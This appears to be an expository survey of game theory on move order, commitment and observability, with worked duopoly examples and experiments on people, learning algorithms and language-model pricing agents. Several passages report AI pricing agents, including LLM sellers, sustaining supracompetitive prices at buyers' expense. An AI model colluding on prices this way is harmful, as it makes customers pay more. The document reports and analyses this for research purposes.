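# Move order, commitment and observability in repeated interactions between AI agents

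## What timing, commitment and visibility mean in a repeated game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Economists developed much of it to explain how firms compete, and researchers now apply it to the software that acts for firms. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms already helped to set the prices of roughly a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon by 2015. Vendors have since begun to offer shops agents, built on large language models, that can prepare price changes for a human operator to approve.

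How AI agents fare when they meet the same counterparts repeatedly depends partly on the payoffs and partly on three features of the encounter: move order, commitment and observability. Move order describes what each agent knows when it acts. Commitment is a choice that an agent cannot revise, or can revise only after a delay or by accepting a loss. Observability is what an agent can see of another's current action, past actions or strategy, and how accurately and how soon it can see it. People confuse the three because they often occur together in daily life. A shop that paints its price on the window, for example, has acted before its rival, cannot change the price cheaply, and has shown it to everyone on the street.

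### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

A game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent; for a firm it is usually profit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example, two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect. The payoffs below come from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), with A's payoff first in each cell.

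| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is A's best response either way. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this table, meaning the only set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

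In a repeated game, the agents face the same payoff table every round, and a strategy is a plan for how to act given what the agent has seen so far. Suppose B cooperates until A defects once, then defects forever ("grim trigger"). If A defects, it gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). A's choice depends on the discount factor γ, the weight it puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. The later losses add up to 2γ/(1 − γ), which equals the immediate gain of 2 when γ is 1/2. If γ is at least 1/2, the agents can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium, but defecting in every round is also an equilibrium.

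The repeated game has a great many equilibria. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient agents who see each other's past actions can sustain almost any pair of average payoffs that the table can generate, as long as each agent gets more than 1. Garrido-Merchán's examples include 4.3 for one agent and 1.01 for the other. Reporting that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of this game is therefore of little use without specifying which one.

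### Early, binding and seen

Two firms bid for a contract in sealed envelopes. One sends its bid on Monday, the other on Tuesday, and the buyer opens both on Friday. Game theorists call these bids simultaneous because the second firm bids without knowing what the first one bid. To draw simultaneous moves as a tree, they put the moves in an arbitrary order and group together the positions that the later mover cannot tell apart.

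Move order can affect how people play even when the second mover cannot see the first move. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) tested this with the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount between 4 and 8. Both receive the lower claim, with a bonus for the player who made it and a penalty for the other. Each player does best to undercut the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 4. The experimenters announced who would move first but kept the move hidden. First movers chose the equilibrium claim 37% of the time and second movers 15%. The same treatment had no effect in a trust game.

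Capra and colleagues review earlier experiments that found more regular effects in games with several equilibria, where players tend to settle on the one the earlier mover prefers. Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games*, also found effects of hidden timing, but they were not substantial. Clock order seems to affect people mainly as a hint about what to expect, and it would be rash to base a theory of first-mover advantage on it.

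An early move need not be a commitment, either. A seller who opens a negotiation at $900 but can withdraw the offer at any time has moved first, and visibly, without committing to that price. The buyer may learn something from the figure, but has no reason to treat it as fixed if they expect the seller to come down.

The opposite case is a firm that signs an irrevocable order for a new factory and tells nobody. The firm has committed itself, but its rival will act as it would have without the order. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about trained AI systems, arguing that an agent is not a leader if the follower cannot observe its policy. In the strict sense, a leader fixes its choice first, and the follower sees that choice before responding. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, noted that models of commitment assume both that one player moves first and that the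 other observes the move perfectly, and set out to separate the two assumptions.

A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can show timing, commitment and visibility together. Suppose A moves first and B sees A's action before replying. B has also bound itself to a reaction rule, which fixes in advance how it will respond to each action A might take. In this case, the rule is to copy A. If A knows the rule, it compares a payoff of 3 if both cooperate with 1 if both defect, and cooperates. This reasoning fails if any one of these conditions is missing. If B cannot see A's action, B cannot copy it. If the rule does not bind B, B will answer cooperation with defection to get 5, and A defects because it foresees this. If A does not know about the rule, it expects B to play its best response and again defects.

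The effect of a visible commitment depends on how the other side does best to respond. When a firm commits to high output, its rival usually does best to produce less, which makes their quantities strategic substitutes. Prices are strategic complements when a firm does best to raise its own price a little in response to a rival's increase, as is usually the case. Moving first therefore has quite different effects when firms choose quantities than when they choose prices.

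In repeated games, observability also covers past actions, and it varies in degree. Under perfect monitoring, each agent sees exactly what the others did. Under imperfect public monitoring, all agents see the same noisy signal of what was done. Under private monitoring, each agent sees its own signal. For example, a seller that sees its own sales drop has to guess whether the cause was a rival's discount or a slow week.

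### Measuring cooperation, exploitation and cycling

Agents cooperate when they choose actions that leave them jointly better off than the one-round Nash equilibrium, although each could gain in the short term by acting differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, researchers usually measure the share of rounds in which agents cooperate. That rate depends on the set-up as much as on the agents. Garrido-Merchán points out that an experimenter who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured the threshold of 1/2 and learned nothing about the learning method. The rate also depends on memory, because an agent that remembers no past rounds cannot punish a defection.

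When sellers cooperate, they charge higher prices at their customers' expense. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated a market of four sellers whose goods cost 1 per unit to supply. In the one-round Nash equilibrium, each seller charges 1.33 and earns about 0.08. Any price above that equilibrium price is called supracompetitive. If the sellers acted as a joint monopoly, each would charge 2.05 and earn about 0.20. Buyers would pay about 50% more, and the share of demand that goes to none of the four sellers would rise from 2% to 24%. Because cooperation that benefits the agents can harm their customers in this way, a cooperation score means little unless we know who gained and who was outside the deal.

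The usual yardstick for sellers is the collusion index, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, define as

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the profit in the one-round Nash equilibrium and πᴹ the profit under joint monopoly. The index is 0 at the Nash level and 1 at the joint monopoly level. In Lee's market, an average profit of 0.14 gives an index of about 0.49.

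The index is negative when prices fall below the Nash level, but also when they rise so far above the monopoly price that customers leave. Lee therefore reports a price index beside it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) replaces profits with prices in the formula itself but keeps the same symbol. The two versions can differ considerably. If all four of Lee's sellers charged a price halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, the price version would be 0.5 and the profit version about 0.67.

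A high index also doesn't prove that the algorithms are using a collusive strategy. Calvano and colleagues hold that collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. They point to earlier simulations in which algorithms without memory or foresight restricted their output even more than far-sighted ones did. Such algorithms cannot punish undercutting, so their high prices more likely came from a failure to learn.

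Exploitation occurs when one agent gains by leaving another party worse off than a stated benchmark. Suppose that B always cooperates and A defects in every second round, so that A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. This is exploitation if the benchmark is steady mutual cooperation, which would give B 3, but not if it is the Nash equilibrium, which would give B 1. The exploited party may also be outside the game, as buyers are when sellers keep prices at the monopoly level.

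Computer scientists sometimes use "exploitation" for the payoff an agent forgoes by not playing its best response. For Calvano and colleagues' trained algorithms, this loss was mostly below 0.5%, so even a very clever opponent could gain little from them. The paper left open whether an opponent could exploit the algorithms while they were still learning.

Cycling means that actions or strategies keep moving through a recurring pattern. Matching pennies is the smallest example. Two agents each show heads or tails; one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The loser always does better by switching, and if the loser switches each time, the agents are back where they began after four switches. Each averages 0 over the cycle, the same as at the game's only equilibrium, where both choose at random. A steady average payoff can therefore hide a cycle, so researchers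 have to look at the sequence of actions and measure the length of the repeating pattern.

When Calvano and colleagues did this for 1,000 sessions at one setting of their algorithms, 64% ended at constant prices, 24% alternated between two sets of prices and 12% went through longer cycles. The alternation may be an artifact of the price grid, since the sellers' target price may have fallen between two prices they could choose. The collusion index was somewhat lower in the longer cycles (0.79) than at constant prices (0.86).

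### Learning algorithms and language-model agents

A learning algorithm chooses an action, receives feedback and adjusts its strategy. Q-learning, the method Calvano and colleagues studied, keeps a table with one entry for each combination of situation and action. Each entry is a running estimate of the present and future profit from taking that action in that situation. After each round, the algorithm moves the entry it just used toward the profit it earned plus the discounted value of the highest entry for the new situation. It usually picks the action with the highest entry but sometimes tries one at random, and does so less often as time passes.

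The algorithms learn slowly. With two sellers, 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, the table has 3,375 entries, and at mid-range settings the algorithms took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. Some other algorithms have a mathematical guarantee about their regret, which is how far their payoff falls short of what the best single fixed action would have earned in hindsight.

A language-model agent is a large language model that is given a goal, a memory and the ability to act. In Lee's experiment, each agent received a fixed prompt that instructed it to maximize long-run profit. It also received a table of the last 20 rounds and two notes of at most 40 words, a plan and an insight, that it had written the round before. It replied with a price and two new notes. Lee never told the agents how demand responded to prices. Their goal was stated only as text, whereas in Q-learning the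 profit enters the update rule as a number.

### What theorems, simulations and experiments can establish

A small change in a theorem's assumptions can undo its conclusion. Bagwell proved that even slight noise in the follower's view of the first move eliminates the leader's advantage. van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, then showed that this result depends on excluding equilibria in which agents randomize. Repeated games add the difficulty that the theory identifies which outcomes agents could sustain but does not predict which one a particular learning process will reach (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026, *How language model agents reshape price competition*).

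Simulations address that gap, but only for the algorithms they test. In the same paper, the researchers paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller takes all the demand. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB had ended in the competitive region, as had five of the seven pairings with it. When two copies of UCB played each other, prices stayed near the ceiling. No single conclusion about learning algorithms in general would fit all of these results.

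It is also unclear how closely the simulated algorithms resemble the ones in use, since firms seldom disclose their pricing software. A study of German petrol stations, cited in a 2025 survey by Bichler and colleagues, offers a partial check. It found that margins rose 28% in two-station markets once both stations had adopted pricing software, with no such change in local monopolies. That pattern is consistent with weaker competition, but it isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

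Experiments with language-model agents show how particular models behave under particular prompts, and the results vary widely. Lee found that when all four sellers in a market ran the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the possible monopoly gain, Gemini sellers 72%, DeepSeek sellers 24% and GPT sellers none. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with reasoning set to the minimum, so I would not assume the ranking holds for the strongest models.

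How a seller deploys a model also affects prices. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that used the raw price history to post one price per round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that used summaries to set a probability distribution over prices every 25 or 50 rounds drifted toward the competitive level.

Details with no strategic meaning can also shift the results. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a bias toward particular action labels. When the researchers swapped the letters, the models' choices followed the letter rather than its position in the list. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports the most unconditional defection under English prompts and the most unconditional cooperation under Vietnamese ones. The same paper traces an asymmetry between agents to the order in which the prompt names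 them, and suggests that models treat the agent named first as having higher status or a first-mover advantage. Experiments that use language models to study move order therefore need to vary the order of names separately from the order of moves, or they may measure the effect of name order instead.

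## Who gains from moving first, and what happens when the move is hard to see

Economists have mostly studied first moves in markets with two sellers. Suppose two firms make the same good at no cost. If firm 1 produces q₁ units and firm 2 produces q₂, each unit sells for 12 − q₁ − q₂, so firm 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). Firm 1's best response is to produce 6 − q₂/2 units, which is half a unit less for every extra unit firm 2 makes, so the two quantities are strategic substitutes.

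If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 4, because 4 is the best response to 4. The price is 4 and each firm earns 16. Economists call this the Cournot equilibrium.

Now suppose firm 1 fixes its output first and firm 2 sees it. Firm 1 can work out that firm 2 will produce 6 − q₁/2. The price is then 6 − q₁/2, so firm 1 earns q₁(6 − q₁/2), which is highest when q₁ is 6. Firm 2 responds with 3 and the price falls to 3. Firm 1, the leader, earns 18, and firm 2, the follower, earns 9. This is the Stackelberg outcome, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934.

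| | Firm 1 output | Firm 2 output | Price | Firm 1 profit | Firm 2 profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous choice** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| **Firm 1 leads** | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| **Joint monopoly** | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

The leader earns half the joint monopoly profit, and buyers pay half the monopoly price. Compared with simultaneous play, the leader gains 2 and the follower loses 7, so by that benchmark the leader exploits the follower.

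The leader's profit depends on its inability to change its output later. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1 would do better to cut its output to 4.5, which would earn it 20.25. If firm 2 suspected that firm 1 could still cut back, it would produce more than 3 and the leader's advantage would shrink.

A visible quantity can also reveal what the leader knows. *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987) models a leader with private information about demand. The follower infers that information from the leader's output, so the leader produces less to try to make demand look weak. Under a wide range of conditions, the follower is better off than the leader.

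### In price competition it usually pays to follow

Suppose instead that the firms sell similar but not identical goods and choose prices. Each firm's sales are 8.4 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, again with no costs. If they choose simultaneously, both charge 5.60 and earn 31.36. If one leads, it charges 6.00 and earns 31.50, while the follower charges 5.70 and earns 32.49. Both earn more than under simultaneous play, but the follower's gain is about eight times the leader's.

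van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous price leadership*, cite Gal-Or's *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985), among others, for this result and explain why it holds for identical firms. The leader sets a high price because it expects the follower to raise its own price in response. If the follower matched the leader at 6.00, each would earn 32.40. The follower does a little better by charging 5.70, and the customers it attracts come partly from the leader. So the leader bears most of the cost of raising prices, and the follower gets most of the benefit. Lee's experiments raise the same question of who leads and who collects among sellers run by language models.

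Both prices in this example are supracompetitive. The joint monopoly profit is 35.28 per firm, so the collusion index is 0.16. But neither firm is rewarding or punishing the other, and the market lasts only one round. Anyone who compares pricing algorithms with a simultaneous-move benchmark should therefore check whether the algorithms move simultaneously. If one algorithm reprices only after seeing the other's price, some of the measured "collusion" may come from move order alone.

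### When firms choose their own timing

In the quantity market, both firms want to lead, but if each commits to 6 units, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. In the price market, both would rather follow. The theory so far takes the roles as given, so it cannot explain which firm leads and which follows.

Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) let firms choose when to move, in two versions of the game. In the version with observable delay, each firm first announces whether it will move early or late, and the firms then set their quantities or prices in that order. When firms set quantities, announcing "early" is better whatever the rival does. If the rival moves early, a firm earns 16 by also moving early and 9 by waiting. If the rival waits, the firm earns 18 by moving early and 16 by waiting. Both firms therefore move early, and the result is again the Cournot outcome. When firms set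 prices, each does better moving at a different time from its rival, so one leads and the other follows.

The other version, action commitment, is closer to how a firm might seize the lead. A firm that moves early must fix its quantity without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. A firm that waits sees any early quantity before choosing its own. *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) sets out the three equilibria without randomization: either firm leads and the other follows, or both commit early to their Cournot quantities. Hamilton and Slutsky discard the Cournot equilibrium because waiting is never worse than committing to the Cournot quantity of 4 and is sometimes better. For example, if the rival commits to 6, a firm earns 9 by waiting and 8 by committing to 4. They predict that one firm will lead and the other will follow, but not which firm will lead.

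van Damme and Hurkens address this for firms with different costs. They ask which firm takes the larger risk by waiting, given that each is unsure what the other will do. In both quantity and price competition, the firm with lower costs ends up leading. This gives it the better role when firms choose quantities and the worse one when they choose prices. The high-cost firm has more to gain from following on price, so it holds out longer.

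### Do human leaders get the predicted advantage?

*Stackelberg Beats Cournot* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2001) compared the two kinds of quantity market in the laboratory. The price was 30 minus total output, and each unit cost 6 to make. This is the market from the start of this section with every quantity doubled, so the predicted profits are four times as large. In the predicted Cournot outcome, each player produces 8 and earns 64. In the predicted Stackelberg outcome, the leader produces 12 and earns 72, while the follower produces 6 and earns 36.

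The participants played ten rounds in assigned roles, some with a new randomly chosen partner each round and others with the same partner throughout. With random partners, Cournot players produced 8.07 units on average, almost exactly as predicted. Stackelberg leaders produced 10.19 units, less than predicted, and followers produced 8.32, more than predicted.

A leader and follower producing those averages would earn about 56 and 46, while two Cournot players producing their average would earn about 63 each. Actual average profits depend on how much choices varied, but the comparison suggests that leaders did better than followers and worse than Cournot players. Buyers gained from the Stackelberg markets, since total output was 18.5 there and 16.1 in the Cournot markets. Stackelberg markets also produced more than Cournot markets when partners stayed together, partly because fixed Cournot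 pairs colluded to some extent.

The followers' behavior explains most of the leaders' poor result. When a leader produced 7 units or fewer, followers chose almost exactly the quantity that maximized their own profit. When a leader produced more, followers exceeded their profit-maximizing quantity by more than one unit on average, which reduced their own profit but reduced the leader's more. According to Huck and colleagues, leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the amount that is optimal in theory.

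The same researchers then let players choose their own timing under the action commitment rules. Thirty participants played 30 rounds with random partners. They committed early in 61% of cases, but only 9.8% of those commitments were to the leader's quantity of 12. The most common early choices were 8, the Cournot quantity, and 10. Over time, more players committed to 6 or 7, which are cooperative choices. A profit-maximizing follower should produce 12 − 0.5q when the leader produces q, and the leader's advantage comes from this cutback. The followers in the experiment instead produced about 6.98 + 0.154q, so on average they increased their output when the leader increased its own.

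*Do People Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) describes a test of observable delay by Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006) in which moving early was always the better choice. A substantial share of players waited anyway, and that share fell only slowly.

These human results apply less to software that only maximizes profit than to agents that behave like people. A program that computes its best response to the leader's output has no reason to retaliate in a single encounter, so a leader could earn the textbook advantage against it.

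### Bagwell's argument, step by step

So far, the follower has always seen the leader's move perfectly. Bagwell challenges this assumption with a small game in which the leader and the follower each choose S (the Stackelberg action) or C (the Cournot action). Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs below, with the leader's first, and computes the equilibria.

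| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower move simultaneously, the leader prefers C whatever the follower does. C earns the leader 6 rather than 5 if the follower plays S, and 4 rather than 3 if the follower plays C. The follower does best to match the leader's move, so both play C and earn 4 each. If the follower sees the leader's move first, it will match that move, so the leader chooses S, which earns it 5 instead of 4. Compared with simultaneous play, visible commitment raises the leader's payoff by 1 and lowers the follower's by 2.

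Now suppose the follower sees a signal, "S" or "C", that matches the leader's move 99% of the time, whichever move the leader makes.

There is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays S. In such an equilibrium, the follower would correctly anticipate S, so if it saw the signal "C", it would conclude that the signal was one of the 1% that are wrong and play S anyway. But if the follower plays S whatever it sees, the leader can switch to C and earn 6 instead of 5.

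If the leader always plays C, the follower treats any "S" signal as an error and always plays C. The leader earns 4 from C and would earn 3 from S, so it has no reason to switch. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, and its outcome is the same as in the simultaneous game. The leader therefore gains nothing from moving first, even though it cannot take the move back.

The argument still holds at 99.9% accuracy, because either signal can still follow either action. The follower can therefore always attribute an unexpected signal to noise, whereas under perfect observation a "C" signal would prove that the leader had played C, even if the follower expected S.

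### The reply: a leader that is slightly unpredictable

Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose some actions at random. Van Damme and Hurkens based their 1997 reply on this equilibrium because it is close to the Stackelberg outcome when noise is low.

Let ε be the probability that the signal is wrong, and suppose the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε. At ε = 0.01, the probability that the leader plays S and the signal wrongly shows "C" is 0.99 × 0.01. The probability that the leader plays C and the signal correctly shows "C" is 0.01 × 0.99. These are equal, so a follower who sees "C" cannot dismiss it as an error. The follower expects 2.5 from either reply, so it is willing to randomize between them.

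The leader must also be indifferent between its two actions, or it would not randomize. It earns 3 plus 2 times the chance that the follower plays S if it chooses S itself, and 4 plus 2 times that chance if it chooses C. For these to be equal, playing S must make the follower 50 percentage points more likely to play S. The follower achieves this by always playing S after an "S" signal and playing S after a "C" signal with probability

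r = (1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε)

At 1% noise, r is about 0.49. If the leader plays S, the follower plays S about 99.5% of the time, so the leader earns 3 + 2 × 0.995, or about 4.99, which is almost the 5 it would earn with perfect visibility. This works only if the leader is slightly unpredictable, because otherwise the follower would have no reason to use the signal.

In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1% of the time and earns about 4.01. Turocy found that the equilibrium favorable to the leader exists when the signal is accurate at least 75% of the time. This agrees with the formula, since r falls to zero at ε = 0.25.

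Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory of how players choose among equilibria, and it selects the one close to Stackelberg. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended part of the reply to games with more players. They showed that at least one outcome that backward reasoning supports when moves are perfectly visible remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when observation is slightly noisy, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs.

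But agents that learn by trial and error may not find that equilibrium. Schlag and Oechsler, in *Loss of Commitment*, compared several learning and evolutionary processes in Bagwell's example. Only one, in which players continuously shift toward their current best response, always led to the Stackelberg outcome. All the others could end at Cournot, and in typical cases Cournot was the only long-run result.

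### What people do with a noisy signal

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the disagreement directly. They used a game with the same structure as Bagwell's, in which the leader earned 4.80 German marks at the Stackelberg outcome and 3.20 at the Cournot outcome. Three groups of 40 students played five rounds with signals that were 100%, 99% or 90% accurate. Nobody met the same opponent twice, so players could not build reputations.

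The experimenters had participants draw numbered chips from an urn to make the noise credible. The leader's real choice was on a sticker inside an envelope, and the experimenters wrote the signal on the outside. The follower could open the envelope only after choosing. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group chose S.

| Round | 100% accurate | 99% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
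| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

At 99% accuracy, leaders moved toward S, although Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that they would move away from it. They ended up choosing S more often than leaders whose moves were perfectly visible. Huck and Müller suspect that the players without noise got bored, and that drawing chips and opening envelopes kept the others interested.

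At 90% accuracy, most leaders started with C, so Bagwell's prediction had some support among beginners. Another session, in which 22 students played ten rounds, showed how play changed with experience. Three of the 11 leaders chose S in the first round, and nine of the 11 chose it in each of the last three.

Followers made this possible by mostly believing the signal. Across the noisy sessions, they saw an "S" signal 212 times and replied with C only 16 times, whereas a follower in Bagwell's pure equilibrium would have replied with C every time. Leaders learned that followers believed the signal, and they took advantage of it.

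This is strong evidence against Bagwell's pure equilibrium as a description of experienced players in this game. It is weaker evidence for the mixed equilibrium, because few followers saw a "C" signal late in the sessions, so there was little chance to check whether they randomized as predicted. Huck and Müller also warn that play might settle between Cournot and Stackelberg if players could choose from more than two quantities.

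### When looking costs something

In many settings, the follower can see the leader's move clearly, but only by spending money or time. Várdy (2004) studied a follower who must pay a fee to see the move and otherwise sees nothing. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) reports that in this setting the leader's advantage again disappears from every equilibrium without randomization, however small the fee. If the follower already knows what the leader will do, it has no reason to pay, and a leader who knows the follower won't look has no reason to stick to the Stackelberg action.

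Randomization can preserve the leader's advantage in Bagwell's table. If looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower looks half the time and matches what it sees, and otherwise plays S without looking. The leader earns 5 on average whether it plays S or C, and the follower's average gain from matching the occasional C equals the 0.01 it loses by looking.

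In many standard markets, the first mover can't keep its advantage this way. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that if looking at the first move has even a small cost, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the move were completely hidden. This holds in the usual markets where firms choose quantities and in markets where they set prices for differentiated goods. The duopoly with a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂ illustrates why. Whatever the chance that firm 2 will look, firm 1's expected profit rises to a single peak and then falls as it increases its output, so it has one best quantity and no reason to randomize. Firm 2 can predict that quantity and won't pay to see it, so both firms go back to producing 4 units.

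Morgan and Várdy also found that commitment regains its value when players are not perfectly rational, as in a model where they choose better actions more often than worse ones. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue more broadly that the results on costly and noisy observation assume the follower has no doubt about what the leader will do. Even a little doubt about the leader's goals or competence gives looking some value, and once followers have a reason to look, leaders can have a reason to commit. Their account seems the better guide for real agents, which rarely know each other's strategies that well. Still, the follower has to gain more from looking than it pays, so a high fee could leave the leader's move unseen in practice.

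### Missing signals, wrong signals and small errors

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also consider a case in which the follower sometimes misses the leader's move but never misreads it. Only the follower knows whether it has seen the move. In their example, the leader earns 7 if its lead succeeds and 6 under simultaneous play. Leading remains an equilibrium without randomization if the follower sees the move at least three quarters of the time. If the follower sees it no more than two thirds of the time, the only such equilibrium is the simultaneous outcome.

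So a leader can keep its full advantage even if the follower misses the move 25% of the time, whereas a 1% chance of a wrong signal eliminates the pure Stackelberg equilibrium in Bagwell's game. The follower can ignore a signal that might be wrong, but it has to respond to one it knows is correct, even if it expected something else. For agents that share a data feed, a gap marked as missing may therefore weaken commitment less than an occasional false reading that looks like a correct one.

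The size of the errors also matters. In *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026) study a quantity duopoly in which the follower's signal always falls within a narrow band around the leader's true output. Maggi (1999) had shown that, in every equilibrium of this market without randomization, both firms produce Cournot quantities. Greinecker and colleagues also require the follower to respond sensibly even to signals it did not expect. Under this requirement, the leader earns almost the full Stackelberg profit in every equilibrium if the band is narrow enough.

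In the quantity market from the start of this section, suppose the follower expects the leader to produce 4 but receives a signal of 6, and the signal is never off by more than 0.1. The leader must have produced between 5.9 and 6.1. The follower cannot treat the signal as a misread 4, so its best response is close to 3. The leader can therefore count on earning nearly 18 by producing 6, so no equilibrium can give it much less.

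When errors are small enough, these equilibria also involve some randomization. If the follower expected exactly 6 units, it would respond in the same way to nearly every signal that an output of 6 could generate. The leader would then gain by cutting its output slightly toward its own best response, because the follower's reply would almost always be the same. So the follower cannot be certain of exactly 6 in equilibrium.

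A price feed that rounds to the nearest cent gives deployed agents errors of this limited kind. Bagwell's argument could apply to a program that sometimes reads the price of the wrong product, however rarely it does so, because that error is not limited in the same way.

A commitment can also be imprecise. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study a leader who can commit only to a set of actions and chooses from it later. If the available sets are separate intervals that together cover all the leader's actions, its payoff lies between its Cournot and Stackelberg payoffs. With other collections of sets, the leader can earn less than its lowest Cournot payoff. Leaders can also commit to random choices or to reaction rules, which sometimes give them a higher payoff than any single fixed action.

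### Gaining by refusing to look

The follower in the quantity market earns 9 when it sees the leader's output and 16 when the two firms move simultaneously. It would gain by refusing to look, as long as the leader knew it had refused. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that the follower loses because the leader knows the follower has the information and acts accordingly, not because the information itself is harmful.

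Poulsen and Roos tested this idea in a bargaining game. Players A and B each demand a share of 100 points. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. A makes its demand first. If B is going to see it, A can demand 99, since B does better with 1 point than with nothing. If B has committed not to look, and A knows this, the demands are in effect simultaneous. Many splits are then possible in equilibrium, but an equal split is the obvious one, so B can expect 50.

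If A cannot tell whether B will look at A's demand, B's decision cannot influence that demand, so B might as well look and respond to it.

The experiment involved 254 participants in Copenhagen, who kept the same role for 15 rounds and met randomly chosen partners. When A could see B's decision, fewer than 40% of B players chose not to look at first, but more than 85% did by the end. When A could not see the decision, an average of 18% of B players chose not to look. In a treatment where B decided after A had made its demand, the figure was 11%. The difference between 18% and 11% was not statistically significant, so when A could not see B's decision, it had no clear effect whether B decided before or after A's demand. People learned when ignorance would help them, but more slowly than they learned when information would.

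Once B had visibly refused to look, A asked for exactly 50 points in about 90% of cases. B players then earned 46.3 points on average, compared with 34.6 in a separate treatment where B always saw A's demand. Theory suggests that A would lose about half its earnings, but A's average fell only from 48.9 to 46.1, because B players who saw a large demand had often refused to go along with it. When A asked for 80 points, 70% of them demanded more than the remaining 20, which left both players with nothing. By refusing to look, B gave up the chance to punish a large demand but also removed most of A's reason to make one, and the two players lost fewer points to failed deals.

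## What an agent can commit to, and how speed makes a commitment stronger

The leaders so far have mostly committed to a single action, such as an output of 6 units. An agent can also commit to a probability of taking each action, or to a rule for reacting to what the other agent does. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses the table below to show what committing to probabilities adds. The leader's payoff comes first.

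| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader earns 1 more from U than from D whatever the follower does. If the two choose simultaneously, the follower therefore expects U and plays L, and each earns 1. If the leader visibly commits to D, the follower plays R and the leader earns 2. Merely announcing D would achieve nothing, because the leader would still earn 1 more by playing U.

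The leader earns even more if it commits to playing D 51% of the time and U 49% of the time. The follower then earns an average of 0.51 from R and 0.49 from L, so it plays R, and the leader earns an average of 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the mix approaches 50-50, the leader's payoff approaches 2.5. That limit is the leader's Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to a strategy, whether fixed or random.

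When the leader commits to D, the follower earns 1, the same as in simultaneous play. Committing to the even mix instead cuts the follower's payoff to about 0.5, so the leader exploits the follower if the benchmark is simultaneous play.

The follower must see the probabilities but must not see which action is drawn. If the leader tossed a coin and then showed the follower the resulting action, the follower would answer U with L and D with R, and the leader would average only 1.5.

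Committing to a single visible action can also backfire. In matching pennies, a player who commits to heads loses every round, while one who commits to an even mix breaks even on average. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that a leader who can commit to the best mix never does worse than in simultaneous play. The theorem covers two players with finitely many actions. It assumes that the leader is bound by the commitment and that the follower knows the exact probabilities and always plays a best response.

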